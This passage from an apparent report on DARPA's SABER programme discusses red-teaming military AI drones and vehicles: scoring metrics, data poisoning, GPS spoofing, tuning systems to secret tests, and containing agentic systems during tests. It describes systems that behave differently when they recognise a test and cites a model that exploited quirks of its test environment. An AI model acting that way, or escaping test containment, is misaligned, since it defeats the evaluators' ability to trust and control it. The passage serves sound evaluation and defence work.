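This gives the red team a good deal of independence from the developers, but less from its own results. The government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates their effects, and the programme's main metric measures how well that same team did:

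score = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise. Here are invented figures for the drone, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost:

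| | First experiment | Last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score | 1.38 | 2.00 |

The score rises by 45%, although the drone completes as many missions under attack as before. The improvement is real, because a cheaper and faster attack is more dangerous, but the higher score does not mean that the attack disrupts the drone more. The red team should publish P, T and C separately. DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost only after the first experiment, and may change the weights between exercises, so the ground vehicle's score will not be comparable with the drone's.

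The definition of P also needs care. Bastian lists the drone's mission success rate as its normal measure and its failure rate as the measure under attack. If the red team calculated P by dividing the failure rate by the success rate, a more damaging attack would raise P and lower the team's score. The comparison in the call for proposals avoids this because it uses the same performance measure with and without the attack.

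SABER will test hybrid systems only in part. In the ground vehicle exercise, the red team's direct targets include the software that estimates position, labels objects and builds the world model. The team can affect the planners only through errors in those components, because the call excludes direct manipulation of anything downstream of the AI. An attack that hides a parked car from a search drone's detector would therefore be allowed, but adding a false keep-out zone to the planner's mission file probably would not, although it could ruin the search just as effectively.

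By October 2026, SABER had contractors but no published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Whether the 24 months began in February or May, the planned ground-vehicle exercise would be under way in October 2026, and the drone exercise would follow in 2027. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes its aims but reports no findings.

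Outsiders may also learn little later on, because participants in the exercises need at least a Secret-level security clearance and DARPA reviews all publications. The red team will share its findings with the systems' owners. Making those systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, according to the FAQ, so somebody else will have to repair the faults and test the repairs.

### What is red teaming for?

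SABER's red team attacks an existing system as an enemy would. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) consider this kind of work only a small part of red teaming. They trace red teaming to war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and to later military units that challenged their own side's assumptions. In their view, AI red teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models, mainly generative ones.

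They propose *micro-level* red teaming, which examines the model, and *macro-level* red teaming, which examines the whole system and its use at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. For the search drone, the team might find problems that no attack on the detector would reveal, such as that phone calls from residents locate stolen cars faster, or that a tired operator will accept every report the drone makes.

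*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, defines red teaming as a third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. It treats red teaming as a subset of AI testing, which is in turn part of software testing. On this view, a drone with a neural network is still a software system, and a red team can use established procedures instead of inventing its own.

Like proponents of the narrower approach, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want AI red teams to learn from decades of experience in cyber security, including how to report faults and monitor systems after release. The two sides disagree about how much a red team should question. Bastian takes a middle position. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complains that earlier work focused too much on the model and ignored the sensors, data links and surroundings. SABER therefore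 covers a wide range of entry points, but not whether the army should use the vehicle at all.

The narrow approach is better suited to checking a developer's claim, because the claim and threat model define what counts as a successful attack. The broad approach can show that the developers made the wrong claim, for instance by promising accurate reports when the operators need fast ones. One team should not do both jobs for the same drone, because a red team that has spent a year advising on the design would then be judging its own advice. The buyer can use one team for advice during development and another for the final test.

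Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that red teaming is just a performance unless organisations record each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new one.

### When the test becomes familiar

The developers learn something about the test from each round, even if they never see a mission. Suppose they submit 20 versions of the drone to a secret set of 100 missions and learn only the scores. If every version has a long-run success rate of 60% and the scores differ only by chance, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. If the developers keep that version and report its score, they will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

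The evaluator can limit the number of submissions, publish how many each developer made, and test the chosen version on new missions. It can also return less detail. A developer who learns only that the drone failed in 12 missions has less information for tuning it to the test than one who learns that it failed whenever the car stood beside a white garage. But developers need that detail to repair the drone, so the evaluator should give full reports on practice missions and only totals on the final ones.

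Attackers can become too familiar with a system as well. SABER's red team attacks the same type of ground vehicle in four experiments over nine months. Its score may rise because it has found generally useful attacks or because it has learned the quirks of that vehicle. Bastian argues that the methods should work on new systems because the vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. The red team could test this in the first drone experiment by trying its ground-vehicle methods before adapting them.

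A system may also behave differently, without any intention to deceive, because something about a mission marks it as a test. Suppose the drone's developers trained a learned controller in a simulator with perfect GPS and penalised it heavily for flying near keep-out zones, then trained it further on real flights with a lighter penalty. The controller may learn to stay well clear of the zones only when the GPS signal is free of noise. It will then pass every test in the simulator but fly closer to the zones outdoors.

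The red team can look for such behaviour in the symbolic part by reading the rules. A rule that lowers the speed limit at the test range's coordinates would be easy to spot. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so the team has to compare behaviour. It can fly pairs of simulated missions identical except for one clue, such as the GPS noise. If the drone entered a zone in 2 of 200 missions with the clue and 14 of 200 without it, and never in both missions of a pair, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.4% of the time. An even split would rule out only that clue.

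The problem may be harder with a language model, which can use background knowledge to interpret subtle clues. If a language model turned the operator's briefing into a mission plan, a mention of "scenario 14" might be enough for it to identify the mission as a test. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, showed that a capable model can find and exploit peculiarities of a test environment. A red team should therefore use briefings copied from real operations and check whether small changes in wording change the system's behaviour.

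### Keeping the attack inside the test

A field test can expose other people to the attack. If the red team transmits a fake GPS signal strong enough to fool the drone at 200 metres, an aircraft 2 kilometres away in open air receives one hundredth of the power that reaches the drone. Genuine GPS signals are so weak that this may still disrupt the aircraft's receiver. The team can avoid the risk by feeding the false signal into the drone's receiver through a cable, or by altering the position estimate in software. These methods test the drone's response but not whether an attacker could deliver the signal, a step DARPA says earlier research neglected.

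Bastian's slides list the lack of suitable test sites as a separate gap. In 2025, the Pentagon had no testing ground where an AI red team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks.

Poisoned data can remain in a system's training set after the test ends. DARPA plans to examine poisoned data pipelines in SABER, though it doesn't guarantee that the systems' owners will retrain on the altered data. For the search drone, the red team should poison only a copy of the training set and list every image it changes. After the test, the developers can use the list to check that none of those images is in the set they will use to train the drone they sell. The team should protect its attack tools with similar care, because a pattern that hides cars from the drone would work just as well for anyone who stole the file.

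Systems that can use computer networks need stronger barriers. A conventional route planner can only choose where the drone flies. If a language model writes and runs the mission software, it may also be able to contact outside servers, install programs or use passwords left on the test computer. The network should block every connection that the test does not need. Instructing the system to stay within the test is not enough, since the test may be meant to find out whether it obeys instructions. The red team can supply copies of the map server and other services, with passwords that work nowhere else.

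Before connecting the system, the team should test these barriers by trying to reach an outside computer from the machine that will run the system. During the test, a person who is not trying to complete the mission should watch the network traffic and be able to cut the connection without the system's cooperation. The team also needs to know beforehand whom to warn if something gets out.

Most of these precautions apply to any autonomous drone with a data link, whether or not it uses a language model. A drone can also physically leave the test area, so it needs a flight boundary enforced by separate hardware that doesn't rely on the position estimate under attack.

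Tight containment can make a test easier for the system to recognise. A sealed range has no passing traffic, and a copied map server may contain only one neighbourhood. The red team can fill the copy with realistic data and put moving cars and pedestrian dummies on the range, but it should not open a real connection just to make the test more convincing.
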